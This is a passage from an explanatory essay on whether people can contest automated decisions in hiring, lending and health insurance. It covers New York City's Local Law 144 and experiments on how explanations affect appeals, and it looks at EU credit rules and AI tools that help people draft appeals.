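Complaining is no easier, because the same guidance asks a complainant for the name and type of the tool, which she is unlikely to know if her complaint is that the employer never told her about it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. A software vendor's blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department had received only two complaints in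 two years. The source is weak, but the figure is consistent with the auditors' findings.

Even a successful complaint wouldn't change a rejection. Employers risk fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but applicants can't sue under this law. An employer doesn't have to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit, although discrimination remains illegal under other laws. So in the calculation at the start of this section, the notice could reach every applicant and still correct no rejections, because it gives applicants no grounds for a challenge and doesn't direct them to anyone who could reconsider the decision.

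The law may do some good in other ways. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and the researchers think the greatest benefit may come from making employers measure and discuss what their software does. The department has promised to handle complaints better. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. If the study covers applicants too, it could examine whether a notice ever led anyone to challenge a rejection.

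### Do explanations make people appeal, or give up?

An explanation could encourage an appeal by giving the person something to dispute, or discourage one by making the decision seem reasonable. Most experiments have measured how fair people think a decision is, which is only loosely related to whether they would challenge it.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional process for approving holiday or home loans. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, a human checking the algorithm's work, and a right to contest the outcome. Explanations made people think the process gave them fairer information, and the right to contest made the procedure itself seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either judgement, and there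 were signs that it made the process look less consistent and more open to bias. The size of the loan made no detectable difference.

Even people who could appeal gave low ratings to how much say and influence they would have, perhaps because they suspected the appeal would be a formality. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on content moderation by Kristen Vaccaro and others, in which none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer.

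Participants in the loan experiment had lost nothing and could not appeal. The results fit two opposite predictions. People who find a process fairer may be more willing to use it, or may see less need to. An earlier study that the researchers discuss found some evidence for both, since explanations improved people's view of the information they received but led them to question how the procedure was set up.

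An empty explanation may also make people more likely to accept a decision. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed. For twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. A meaningless reason may therefore not calm many people after a large refusal, such as for a loan, but it could work well after a small one, such as for a refund.

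A plausible reason can discourage a challenge more than an empty one. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that when an AI adviser explained its recommendations on tasks such as law-school admission questions, people became more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. Those people had no personal stake in the answer, while someone refused a loan has good reason to be suspicious. Still, if Ruth's letter had mentioned only her low income, she could have seen that the reason was true and not challenged the decision, whereas a vaguer letter might have annoyed her enough to phone.

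No trial appears to have tested the most important question here, whether people who receive reasons for an automated refusal file more and better appeals than people who don't. The health insurance data can't be used to test this because every denial comes with some reason. An insurer could compare two versions of its denial letter, one giving a general category and the other naming the missing document or failed criterion, and count the appeals and reversals for each. It should also count appeals from people with hopeless cases, since a good explanation should help them avoid a pointless appeal.

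### What a remedy needs besides information

Several of the cases above failed because people couldn't examine the evidence against them. Receiving the data lets a person check facts, such as whether a loan was repaid, but not a score. Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own case to see whether the outcome changes, without showing them the model. Ruth could remove the default and learn at once whether she would have got the loan without it. In sensitive areas, a licensed representative would run the tests.

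This would add something that the usual methods for explaining models lack. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that several of those methods, including counterfactual explanations and LIME, are of limited value to someone contesting a decision. But Stewart's tests would not help the Houston teachers much. A teacher could learn how her score responds to different pupil results, but she would still need the real records to find out which were wrong.

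Someone also has to be able to change the decision. The Medicare Advantage figures suggest, without proving, that outside review makes insurers more careful. Under Colorado's right to human review, the reviewer can in some cases just confirm that the software worked as intended, which wouldn't help a person whose file is wrong. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further. It gives loan applicants a right to an explanation, which is why Górski argues that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover credit scoring. It also lets them give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation and the challenge are then part of the same procedure, so applicants don't have to find out separately that they can ask for a review.

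Elsewhere in EU law the steps are less closely linked, and people often have to ask for reasons first. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that companies should give explanations without waiting for a request, and that a company that thinks it owes none should have to justify that within a short, fixed period. It also calls for official guidelines on how to go from an explanation to a complaint with the authorities. In the invented example, if only 10% of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants asked for reasons, and those who asked were three times as willing to file as other people, the lender would correct 21 refusals instead of 42.

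People also need enough time to challenge a decision. Many of Michigan's claimants lost their chance to appeal before they knew there was a case against them. A deadline that starts when the agency sends a notice is unfair to people who have moved or stopped checking an account. Starting it when they read the notice would be fairer but harder to administer. Slow decisions on appeals also harm people, because a patient who wins may still have waited weeks for treatment.

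Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people affected by public-sector algorithms wanted help from other people to understand and contest decisions, and wanted to know who was responsible. But in a randomised study of unemployment appeals published in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak found that an offer of free representation by Harvard law students had no clear effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed their cases. The officials hearing the appeals tended to ask the necessary questions. These claimants had also already filed an appeal, and help may be more useful to people who haven't.

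AI tools could provide some of that help cheaply. KFF expects them to help patients and doctors appeal denials and prevent the administrative errors that cause some denials, but warns that federal oversight may be difficult. It gives no figures for how many people use them. Drafting a letter is probably not the main obstacle for someone who doesn't know she can appeal. If such tools tripled the number of appeals against HealthCare.gov insurers, customers would still appeal only about nine denials per thousand.

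More appeals could also lower the quality of each review. If an insurer receives three times as many letters, all fluent but many of them weak, it will be tempted to have software read them, and a patient with a good case might wait longer or get less attention. Independent review would limit that temptation, as long as someone pays for enough reviewers. The tools also depend on the information patients can give them. A program can turn "my doctor says I tried the cheaper drug for six months" into a strong appeal if the denial letter names that drug as the missing step, but it has to guess what to argue if the letter only calls the treatment "not covered".
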